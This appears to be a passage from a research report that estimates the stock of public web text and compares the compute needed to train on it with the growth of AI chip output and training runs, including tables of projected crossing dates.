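| Plain text per web page | 2–4% since 2013 |
| Links that stop working | 2–16% |
| Global internet traffic | 24% in 2016 |

The number of internet users depends on population growth and the spread of access. ITU (2025) reported that it grew by 3.3% in 2025, up from 2.9% the year before. ITU has since revised its 2025 count from 6.0 to 6.1 billion, and its 2026 count of 6.3 billion implies about the same growth rate. Growth from the spread of access is running out, because only 2 billion people remain offline. Connecting all of them would produce a one-time increase of about a third.

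Most of the remaining growth in internet users will come from poorer countries. According to ITU, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. New users in poorer countries may each add less text. The average mobile subscription uses 3.4 gigabytes of data a month in a low-income country and 20 gigabytes in a high-income one. Traffic is a poor measure of how much people write because it is largely video, but the gap gives no reason to expect new users to write more than existing ones.

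The amount each person writes is the hardest driver to measure. Villalobos and colleagues assumed it was constant, partly because tweets per user stayed about level from 2012 to 2020. They saw a similar pattern on other platforms such as Wikipedia. They also tested their growth model on monthly submissions to Reddit, where an S-curve multiplied by exponential growth fitted best. Exponential growth alone missed the slowdown in recent years, and an S-curve alone flattened out completely. This suggests that growth slows after the early rush of new users but doesn't stop.

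The user counts probably don't understate how many people were joining these services, either. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* (2026) counts 5.81 billion active social media identities in October 2026, or 69.9% of the world's population. An identity is not always a separate person, but the figure is already close to the number of people online. Platforms therefore have few internet users left to recruit, so their text can keep growing only if more people come online or existing users write more.

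Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens. Paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and yield less text than Common Crawl already holds. AI systems can produce text far more cheaply, but the estimate of the human-written stock excludes that text.

Longer pages have added a few per cent a year to the amount of public text. The average page in Common Crawl had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, growth of 3.8% a year. More recent figures cover whole pages, including their code. Dividing the total size of each crawl by its number of pages gives 188 kilobytes a page for April 2025, from Common Crawl's announcement, and 189 kilobytes for October 2026. The average size of a whole page therefore barely changed over those 18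 months, but plain text is such a small share of a page that it could still have grown by a few per cent without noticeably changing the total.

### New pages and dead links

The number of web pages is harder to track than their length. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that Google's index held tens of billions of pages between 2006 and 2015, and that its size rose and fell without a lasting trend. Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising because internet users, Wikipedia pages and traffic were all increasing. They offered three possible explanations, each with a different consequence for the stock of text.

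New web pages replace dead ones. Six studies, most of them on references in academic journals, estimate that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. Some of that content moves to a new address, and some disappears. If creation and loss are both around 10% a year, the live web stays the same size while its contents change. A developer who keeps old copies still has the lost text, so their stock grows by the full 10%. Common Crawl publishes its old copies, so any developer can get lost pages that are in its archive.

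Google may instead limit the size of its index to save money or for engineering reasons, dropping less useful pages as better ones appear. The size of the index would then be weak evidence of growth, and the estimate of 510 trillion tokens would be too low. The error in the effective stock would be smaller, because a developer's quality filters would probably remove many of the same pages.

The third explanation is that Google and Common Crawl both overrepresent the English-speaking world or the West, while most new internet users live elsewhere. English makes up about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl but, by one outside estimate, 20% of all web content. If that is right, the web could be 2.25 times larger than the estimate, with most of the missing part in other languages. That larger size would still be within the 95% interval.

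It is also unsafe to infer zero growth by comparing Villalobos and colleagues' study with the earlier one. Villalobos and colleagues reported 250 billion pages, while the earlier study reported tens of billions. They attributed the difference mainly to Google's website, which reports about half as many results as the version they used. But half of 250 billion is 125 billion, which is still more than tens of billions, so either the index grew after 2015 or the two studies differ in some other way.

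Each monthly crawl by Common Crawl is only a sample of the web, as the organisation explains on its statistics page, and its size depends on how many pages the organisation chooses to copy. The drop in its announced totals, from 2.74 billion pages in April 2025 to 2.16 billion in October 2026, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the web is shrinking. The number of new addresses is more informative. In *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, Vaughan (2025) reported 763 million that no previous crawl had visited, and the August 2026 crawl found about 700 million.

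If those two crawls are typical, a year of monthly crawls adds 8 to 9 billion new addresses. That is 11 to 12% of the 75 billion distinct addresses in the 2024 archive, and a somewhat smaller share of today's larger archive. This growth rate matters to developers who train on the archive, but it probably overstates how fast the amount of writing online grows. A new address can lead to a page that has been online for years, or to text the archive already has under another address. It is also hard to judge how complete the archive is, because Common Crawl's software visits pages less and less often if they rarely change.

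### Why the growth rate matters so little

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year. They took an upper limit of 24% from the growth in internet traffic, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching rather than creating pages. The number of users grows by only 2% to 4% a year. The index stayed about the same size while old links died, which suggested that people might create new pages at around 10% a year. They rejected higher rates because the average user would have to create many more pages each year, which the evidence from Twitter and Wikipedia contradicts.

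This last step confuses the amount of text with the rate at which people write it. The stock can grow faster than the number of writers because each year's writing adds to what is already there. In the paper's own model based on internet users, the total in 2024 equals a little over ten years of writing at that year's rate. One more year therefore adds nearly 10%, even if nobody new comes online and nobody writes more. Deletions slow the live web's growth, and the percentage falls as the stock gets larger. The range of 0 to 10% is still reasonable, but the growth rate of an archive that loses nothing belongs near the top.

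At these growth rates, an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 300 to 440 trillion by 2028, a range that includes the 400 trillion at which the projected curves cross. By late 2026, the stock would be at most about 380 trillion. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting figure.

Even if the stock of public text grew by 20% a year, it would run out less than a year later than if it didn't grow at all. Suppose the largest dataset held 13 trillion tokens in early 2024 and grew 2.4-fold a year. It would reach a stock of 300 trillion after 3.6 years if the stock stayed the same, 4.0 years if it grew by 10% a year, and 4.5 years if it grew by 20%. Villalobos and colleagues make the same point over a decade. Growth of 20% a year instead of 10% would leave about 2.4 times as much text, which datasets would use up with one more year of growth. The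 size of the starting stock matters more, though not by much. Villalobos told Nature that ten times as much text would give developers only about three more years.

Growth in the stock of text also adds little to the compute needed to train on all of it. That compute rises with the square of the amount of text, so 5% annual growth in the stock raises it by about 10% a year, and 20% growth would raise it by 44%. By comparison, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

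## What makes GPU production and training compute grow

Each year, the stock of public text grows by at most about 10%, while the computing power that could train on it grows several-fold. The growth rate of computing power depends on which chips one counts. Sevilla compared the text with a year's output of chips, and Filan's dates came from the compute of the largest training run. The installed base, meaning all the AI chips that companies have bought and still run, falls between these two measures.

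### Output, installed base and the largest run

GPUs began as graphics chips for video games and now compete with AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* adds these different chips together by converting each to H100-equivalents, calculated as the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The estimates are based mostly on company revenue, and a typical figure could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

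The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 came to market in large numbers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from January 2026, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), and it covered sales since 2022, including the 2023 surge. Epoch AI found some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

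The installed base follows sales with a delay. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024 and another 9.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, so the base more than doubled in those nine months. Total sales had reached 20.2 million by the end of 2025 (Cottier 2026, *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*). A November 2026 item on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the growth rate of sales. This is expected because a stock that grows mostly by new additions soon grows about as fast as the additions do.

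The largest training runs have grown faster than either. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in total. Longer series covering all notable AI models since 2010 give slightly lower rates, 4.1-fold a year in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and 4.4-fold in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

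| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 3.9 million H100-equivalents (third quarter of 2025) |
| Installed base | 2.6× in the year to late 2026 | about 20 million (end of 2025) |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× since August 2024 | 1.5 million (late 2026) |
| Largest training run | 5× since 2020 | about 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) |

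### The supply chain for AI chips

Nvidia designs its GPUs, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs, usually of silicon and 30 centimetres across, as *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. That paper is from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. TSMC cuts each wafer into many small pieces called dies, then mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the numbers a chip is working on and deliver them fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations. This mounting step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. The dies leave production about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before it ships.

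A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. In 2024, Sevilla told Filan that Nvidia's GPUs used about 5% of TSMC's advanced wafers. Part of the rise from 5% to 12% comes from counting the other three designers.

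At first, packaging limited GPU production more than any other step. Sevilla named it the main reason Nvidia couldn't sell more H100s, and Epoch AI later dated the worst of the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, but industry analysts' figures suggest it rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. That is a 2.6-fold increase in the first year and a slightly less than twofold increase in the second.

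SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips. Micron put the world market for HBM at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and AI chips account for nearly all of it. Memory is the largest component cost of an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, its share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% as total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13–14% of the cost, so chip designers can pay much more for logic wafers without making their products much more expensive.

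AI chips have begun to need more advanced wafers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, host Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, used figures of 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers for each gigawatt of computing capacity built with Rubin chips. Dylan Patel expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026. If all of it were Rubin chips, they would take about 1.8 million advanced wafers, more than half of the 3.2 to 3.5 million that Epoch AI estimated as the whole supply for 2025. The true share for 2026 is lower because Rubin only began to ship that year, but it is probably well above 12%. For the 3-nanometre process alone, SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that AI would take about 60% of the wafers that year.

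AI chips used only 12% of the wafer supply in 2025, so their makers could expand production by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops for wafers. Using the whole supply would increase output about eightfold. If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each wafer yields no more computing power than in 2025, AI chips will take up the whole supply in a little over two years. Better chips would delay this somewhat. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC and its few competitors build new factories, or as chips improve.

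New factories need lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require, and it depends on mirrors from the German optics company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expected ASML to be making about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, and said that Zeiss had only recently accepted that it would need to supply mirrors for that many.

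Dwarkesh Patel found this hard to believe, given the money at stake. By his estimate, a $6 billion investment in a chip factory yields a gigawatt of new computing capacity every year, and each gigawatt brings in $100 billion of AI revenue a year. That revenue figure looks high, since the best figure Dylan Patel gave for any developer works out at $50 billion. Even at half the revenue, the return would be enormous, and one would expect somebody to pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel agreed that the incentive will work eventually. He compared the supply chain to a whip, because a change in demand takes a long time to reach the suppliers at the far end, and he doubted that the mirror makers would expand much faster within the next couple of years.

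TSMC has had its own reasons for caution. Sevilla pointed out that if the company gave most of its capacity to AI chips, it would drive away other customers, and in 2024 it couldn't be sure the AI boom would last.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The compute used in the largest training runs depends on how much money is spent on each run and how much computing power a dollar buys. Sevilla told Filan that hardware efficiency had improved by about 35% a year over the past decade, while training compute grew fourfold a year. Because yearly growth factors multiply, the way to compare them is by their logarithms. Fourfold growth is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and 35% growth is 0.13, so better hardware accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in training compute.

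Newer numbers give much the same answer. Epoch AI has the cost of the largest runs growing 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar growing 1.49-fold:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This almost exactly matches the measured fivefold growth, though partly by luck, because the price figure covers only the years since 2023. Spending contributes 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and performance per dollar contributes 0.17, so about three quarters of the growth comes from developers spending more on each run.

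Chips have improved unevenly. A dollar bought hardly more computing power in mid-2024 than at the start of 2023, but about twice as much once Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up most sales. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, costs about $37,000 compared with $25,000 for an H100, but has 2.5 times the speed, so it provides 1.7 times as much computing power for the money. It also draws 1,200 watts instead of 700, so it provides only about 1.5 times as much computing power per watt.

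A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips or by using them for longer. Larger clusters have been the main cause of growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and the biggest now contain more than 100,000 chips. The contribution of longer runs is less clear. Sevilla recalled that runs lengthened from about one month to about three over the seven years to 2024. That is growth of 17% a year, which would account for roughly a tenth of the total increase in compute. But Epoch AI, using 38 large language models with known or estimated training times, attributed about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. If Epoch AI is right, compute would have grown only 2.9-fold a year if runs had stayed the same length.

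Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for many years ends up behind a competitor who waits, buys better chips and uses better methods. Sevilla compared this to the sequencing of the human genome, where a project that started later with newer technology overtook one that had been running for years.

A simple model gives the length at which waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, and the effective computing power it could use for a new run grows at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before the date, when computing power is lower by a factor of e^(−gT). The total that the run achieves is then proportional to:

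T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, and Sevilla estimated that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these give g of about 1.5, so the best run length is about eight months. If the developer's budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, g is about 2.75 and the best length falls to a little over four months. Current runs of around 100 days are close to that. Sevilla thought in 2024, without much confidence, that runs might become two or three times as long.

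Developers have also gained speed by changing number formats. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second when each number in a model is stored in half as many bits. Sevilla mentioned a recent switch from 16 bits to a mixture that includes 8 bits. A full switch to 8 bits would double the compute from the same chips, which is about 12% a year when spread over the six years since 2020. Developers can halve the bits only a few more times, because each halving reduces precision.

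Spending matters less for the chip industry as a whole. If output grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, spending on AI chips must grow about 1.7-fold. Budgets for the largest runs grow twice as fast. The leading developers have outpaced chip production because their largest runs use a growing share of it.

The steadiness of the growth is still odd, given that each developer chooses its own budget. Sevilla said he had no authoritative explanation. One of his guesses drew on an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described scaling up as something of an art. A developer that jumps to a much larger run risks wasting a huge sum on a failure, so it scales up in steps and learns from each one. If he is right, the steady fivefold trend reflects caution and budgets, which could change much faster than the physics of chips.

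### What pays for it in 2026

Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. Most of that money came from a few very large companies that rent out their data centres or use them for their own products. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their share mainly with investors' money, because they were operating at a loss.

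Dylan Patel argued that this changed during 2026. A megawatt of computing capacity costs a developer roughly $10 to $15 million a year. When OpenAI first served GPT-4, the revenue did not cover that cost. By 2026, Patel said, Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million per megawatt from its best models and could put the difference into training. He also said that Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter and that OpenAI might follow in the third.

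Customer revenue thus pays for a growing part of the training budget, but it falls far short of the cost of building new data centres. Dylan Patel put industry investment at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and about $2 trillion in 2027, when he expected developers to have revenue in the hundreds of billions. The companies that build the data centres and their lenders have to cover the difference. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that combined investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings.

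This makes the spending part of the trend fragile. A developer that loses pricing power, or holds back its best models for safety reasons, earns less per megawatt and can't outbid others for new capacity. Dylan Patel thought this was already happening to some extent in 2026. He estimated that the two developers would have to buy 70–80% of all new capacity, at two to four times the current price, to reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. He called that a very aggressive goal.

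### Sevilla's sum, corrected and updated

Sevilla's estimate of what the world's GPUs could do was a quick calculation during the conversation. He took one million H100s a year, each doing 1e15 operations per second, and multiplied by the roughly 1e7 seconds in 100 days:

10^6 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 10^28 FLOP

A hundred days has 8.64 million seconds, so the product is 8.6e27 FLOP. The larger problem is that chips never reach their peak speed in a real training run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a large run, a million H100s would deliver 3.5e27 FLOP.

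Sevilla's count of one million chips was also too low. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and closely related H200s in 2024. One million fits 2023 better, when Nvidia sold 0.9 million H100s and about 0.1 million H800s, a version for the Chinese market. With 2.7 million chips and 40% utilisation, the result for 2024 is 9.2e27 FLOP. His two errors nearly cancel, so 1e28 is a good estimate of what the H100s of 2024 could have done.

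His wafer share also suggests that a million was too few. About 12% of advanced wafers in 2025 is roughly 400,000 wafers. AI chip sales that year were about 13 million H100-equivalents, or about 33 per wafer. At that rate, 5% of the advanced wafer supply would yield more than five million H100-equivalents. A wafer of H100s provides somewhat less computing power than a wafer of newer chips, but not five times less.

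H100s and H200s made up only half of the AI computing power sold in 2024. The next table repeats the calculation for all AI chips, again over 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chips in the sum | Million H100-equivalents | FLOP at full use | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla's figure | 1 | 8.6e27 | 3.5e27 |
| H100s and H200s sold in 2024 | 2.7 | 2.3e28 | 9.2e27 |
| All AI chips sold in 2024 | 5.3 | 4.6e28 | 1.8e28 |
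| All AI chips sold in 2025 | 13.3 | 1.1e29 | 4.6e28 |
| All AI chips sold in 2026 (projected) | 33 | 2.9e29 | 1.1e29 |

The 2025 row is Cottier's total of 20.2 million minus the 6.9 million sold before 2025. The 2026 row assumes 2.5-fold growth, and two independent figures suggest that this is about right. One is for shipments of Google's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The older sales data give 0.8 million for the same quarter a year earlier, so shipments also grew 2.5-fold. The number of chips was about 800,000 in both quarters, so nearly all of the growth came from more powerful chips.

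The other check uses Dylan Patel's figure of 30 gigawatts. Nvidia's B300 draws about 550 watts per H100-equivalent and Google's TPUv7 about 410. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double the power a data centre needs, so 30 gigawatts would support between 27 and 36 million H100-equivalents.

All the results double if developers train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 2026 output would supply 2.3e29 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Sevilla had guessed that 1e29 FLOP would become possible if TSMC raised the share of wafers for GPUs tenfold, to 50%. Under his assumptions of full utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, the industry passed that level in 2025 with GPUs taking 12% of wafers.

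In practice, no single run could use a year's chips, because competing companies own them, keep them in many places, and use a large share of them to serve customers. Meta, for example, planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024. In 100 days those could supply about 2e27 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8e25, less than 2% of that. Other developers may train more and serve less. Sevilla described an argument by his colleague Ege Erdil that a developer that wants to minimise its total compute should split it about equally between training and serving customers, because overtraining lets it trade one for the other. Sevilla found this plausible for OpenAI but wanted more evidence before relying on it.

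### The largest runs so far

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP to train, the most of any model with a published estimate. That is ten times the estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced 19 months earlier, and implies growth of 4.3-fold a year. Nesov's estimates of 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 lie between the two.

Newer models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI researchers judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into the training that follows pretraining on text. A trend line through record-setting training runs doesn't show such choices.

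OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the training compute of leading 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders don't know how many chips each run used or for how long, so they can only extrapolate. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run of November 2026 at about 4e27 FLOP, and fourfold growth at about 3e27. The timing is also uncertain because Epoch AI dates a model by its release, and Sevilla thought that the models in training or internal testing at any moment could be two to four times larger than the public ones.

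The hardware for a run of that size exists. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Used entirely for training at 40% utilisation, it could deliver about 5e27 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or 1e28 with 8-bit arithmetic. Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough for 1.3e28 or 2.6e28 FLOP under the same assumptions. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electric power that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but OpenAI spread them over several sites and needed many of them to run ChatGPT.

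The largest training runs still use a small share of the compute that newly sold chips could supply. In the year before Grok 4's release, chipmakers sold about 9 million H100-equivalents, which could supply 3.1e28 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Grok 4 used 1.6% of that. The same calculation for Gemini Ultra, with the chips sold in 2023, gives 1.1%. If the compute of the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and chip output grows 2.5-fold, this share doubles every year and would reach 100% in 2031. The largest run's growth has to slow towards the growth rate of chip output well before then, and some forecasters expect this slowdown to start around 2028.

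## How close the match is and how long it lasts

When Sevilla compared text with GPUs on the podcast, he began with a stock of 100 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Common Crawl, but switched to 400 trillion partway through the calculation, which changed his answer. At 400 trillion tokens, the text-implied compute is 5e28 FLOP, five times his estimate for a year's H100s. At 100 trillion, it is 3e27 FLOP, less than a third of that estimate, so he would have concluded that there were more than enough GPUs to train on all the text.

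### How much of the closeness is within the error

The tenfold uncertainty in the effective stock of text produces a hundredfold range in the compute it implies, from 3e27 to 3e29 FLOP. That range is tolerable for predicting when the largest training run will use all the text, because the compute used in the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year and would cross the range in about three years. Yearly chip output grows only 2.5-fold a year, so it would take about five years.

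All the AI chips sold in 2024 could supply 1.8e28 FLOP in a 100-day run at 40% utilisation. The compute implied by the stock of text was between a sixth of that and 16 times it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the stock. Allowing for a factor of 1.5 either way in Epoch AI's chip estimates and a factor of two for 8-bit arithmetic widens the range by only about 6% on a logarithmic scale, if these errors are independent of the error in the estimate of the stock.

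Sevilla's factor of five is therefore well within the error of the estimates. A developer who overtrains fivefold would need the whole stock at 9.6e27 FLOP, almost exactly Sevilla's 1e28.

### Other stocks and other chips

Sevilla could have chosen other figures for both the text stock and the computing power. The table shows the compute needed to train on each of four text stocks, divided by each of five measures of computing power in 2024. A ratio of 1 is an exact match, and a higher ratio means there was more text than the chips could handle. The ratios were calculated for this report from published estimates. They assume 20 tokens per parameter and, for every row except the last, a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

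| Computing power in 2024 (FLOP) | Common Crawl (5e27) | Effective stock (5e28) | Indexed web (8e28) | Whole web (3e30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s sold (9e27) | 0.5 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 310 |
| All AI chips sold (1.8e28) | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 160 |
| Installed base at year end (2.4e28) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 120 |
| OpenAI's chips at year end (1.4e27) | 3.7 | 35 | 56 | 2,100 |
| Gemini Ultra's training run (5e25) | 100 | 960 | 1,600 | 58,000 |

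Nine of the 20 ratios are within a factor of about five of an exact match, including Sevilla's own 5.2. The other 11 range up to 58,000. So whether text and computing power matched in 2024 depends a good deal on how one defines each.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that roughly two thirds of the text in the whole-web column is on closed platforms or in private messages, and no single developer is likely to be able to use all of it. The columns for Common Crawl and the indexed web use raw text, including duplicates and junk. The usual adjustments for quality and repetition multiply the token count by about 0.63 and the compute by 0.4, which would bring the indexed web down to 3e28 FLOP and Common Crawl to 2e27. The chip count should include more than H100s and H200s, since Google trains its models on its own chips.

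The remaining comparison, between the effective stock and all AI chips sold, gives a ratio of 2.6, or 1.5 with the rounded estimate of 300 trillion tokens. So on the best available figures, the two amounts were closer in 2024 than Sevilla thought.

But a training run uses only one developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and used every chip for one 100-day run, it would have had only a thirty-fifth of the compute needed to train on the effective stock.

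Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are worth about 300 trillion tokens of text and its video about 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the indexed web makes the stock about four times as large and raises the implied compute 18-fold, to 1.4e30 FLOP. On the podcast, Sevilla thought images and video would only triple the data, allowing about ten times as much compute.

### When chip output passed the text

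The text stock grows by at most 10% a year, so the text-implied compute grows by at most a factor of 1.1², or 1.21. Chip output has recently grown 2.5-fold. The ratio between them therefore shrinks by at least a factor of two every year:

2.5 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 2.1

Based on Epoch AI's sales data and a fixed stock of 400 trillion tokens, the ratio of text-implied compute to what a year's chips could supply fell from about 49 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, 2.6 in 2024 and almost exactly 1 in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 ratios are somewhat too high because the data for those years leave out AMD, Amazon and Huawei. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the ratio will be 0.4 in 2026 and 0.17 in 2027.

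The time until the crossing follows from the ratio and the two growth rates:

years to crossing = ln(text-implied compute ÷ chip output) ÷ ln(chip growth ÷ text growth²)

For the chips sold in 2024, the numerator is ln(2.6). A fixed stock gives 1.0 years and a stock growing 10% a year gives 1.3, so the crossing came in early 2026. With 300 trillion tokens, it came in mid-2025. New computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a factor of two on either side moves the date by about that long. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would therefore put the crossing in spring 2025. With fivefold overtraining, it came in mid-2024, before the podcast episode was released.

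On central estimates, the world's yearly chip output has already passed the level at which a compute-optimal model would need all the text. If the stock of text is at the upper end of its interval, output has not yet reached that level.

The next table repeats the calculation for other stocks and for the three measures of computing power. "Chip output" means the chips sold over the previous 12 months. For the largest run, the calculation starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and assumes four- to fivefold growth a year. All the calculations hold the stock fixed.

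| Stock | Trillion tokens | Text-implied compute (FLOP) | Chip output passes it | Installed base passes it | Largest run passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stock, low end | 100 | 3.0e27 | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Common Crawl | 130 | 5.1e27 | 2024 | 2023 | 2026–2027 |
| Effective stock, rounded estimate | 300 | 2.7e28 | 2025 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Effective stock where the curves cross | 400 | 4.8e28 | 2026 | 2025 | 2028 |
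| Indexed web | 510 | 7.8e28 | 2026 | 2026 | 2028–2029 |
| Effective stock, high end | 1,000 | 3.0e29 | 2028 | 2027 | 2029–2030 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 2.9e30 | 2030 | 2029 | 2030–2031 |

The dates for the installed base are slightly early because the count includes chips from the day they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running. Allowing for installation makes the dates three to six months later.

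The largest training run passes the central estimates in 2028, two to three years after chip output does. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. If that continues, all its chips together could do the 400-trillion-token run in about mid-2027.

Filan's date holds up reasonably well, since extending the trend from Grok 4 gives the same year as extending it from Gemini Ultra. The date depends on training compute continuing to grow four- to fivefold a year. If the largest run used 4e27 FLOP in November 2026 and compute for the largest run then grew only as fast as chip output, it would reach 4.8e28 FLOP in the second half of 2029.

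### How long the match lasts

How long the match lasts depends on how closely the two amounts have to agree. If they have to agree to within a factor of five in either direction, the match lasts 3.5 years for a fixed stock, because chip output grows 2.5-fold a year and has to grow 25-fold to cross that range. For the central stock of 400 trillion tokens, the match began in mid-2024 and will end in the autumn of 2027. It would last almost a year longer if the stock grew by 10% a year. If the amounts have to agree to within a factor of two, the match lasts only 18 months for a fixed stock.

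Other measures of chip growth give similar results. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it takes 3.9 years to grow 25-fold, from a fifth of the text-implied level to five times that level. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, which would shorten the match to 2.9 years. The compute used in the largest training run grows faster than any of these, so it stays within a factor of five of the text-implied level for only 2.0 to 2.3 years.

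Sevilla's guesses implied that the match would be brief. When Filan asked about 2030, he said that better chips and stockpiling might raise his guess of 1e29 FLOP to 1e30. So he expected GPU production to go from a fifth of the compute needed to train on the text to as much as 20 times that amount. At 2.5-fold growth a year, GPU production would reach 1e30 FLOP in 2029.

### How surprising the match was

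The match lasts only about three and a half years, so it may seem remarkable that Sevilla and Filan happened to be talking during it. One can judge how remarkable this is by converting the gap in FLOP into a gap in time. Chip output grows fivefold in 1.8 years, so two amounts within a factor of five of each other are less than two years from crossing.

Suppose that, before looking at any data, someone thought the crossing was equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-year window around the moment of asking. A match means the crossing falls within two years of that moment, before or after, which covers four of the 20 years. The chance of a match is then one in five.

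How closely the two match depends on the time window, and the data don't determine how long that window should be. But we can calculate how much growth in text a given window implies. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about eight orders of magnitude in 20 years. Because compute scales with the square of the amount of text, this implies an increase in text of about four orders of magnitude.

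| Window | Stocks it allows (trillion tokens) | Chance of a crossing within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40–4,000 | 40% |
| 20 years | 4–40,000 | 20% |
| 40 years | 0.04–4,000,000 | 10% |

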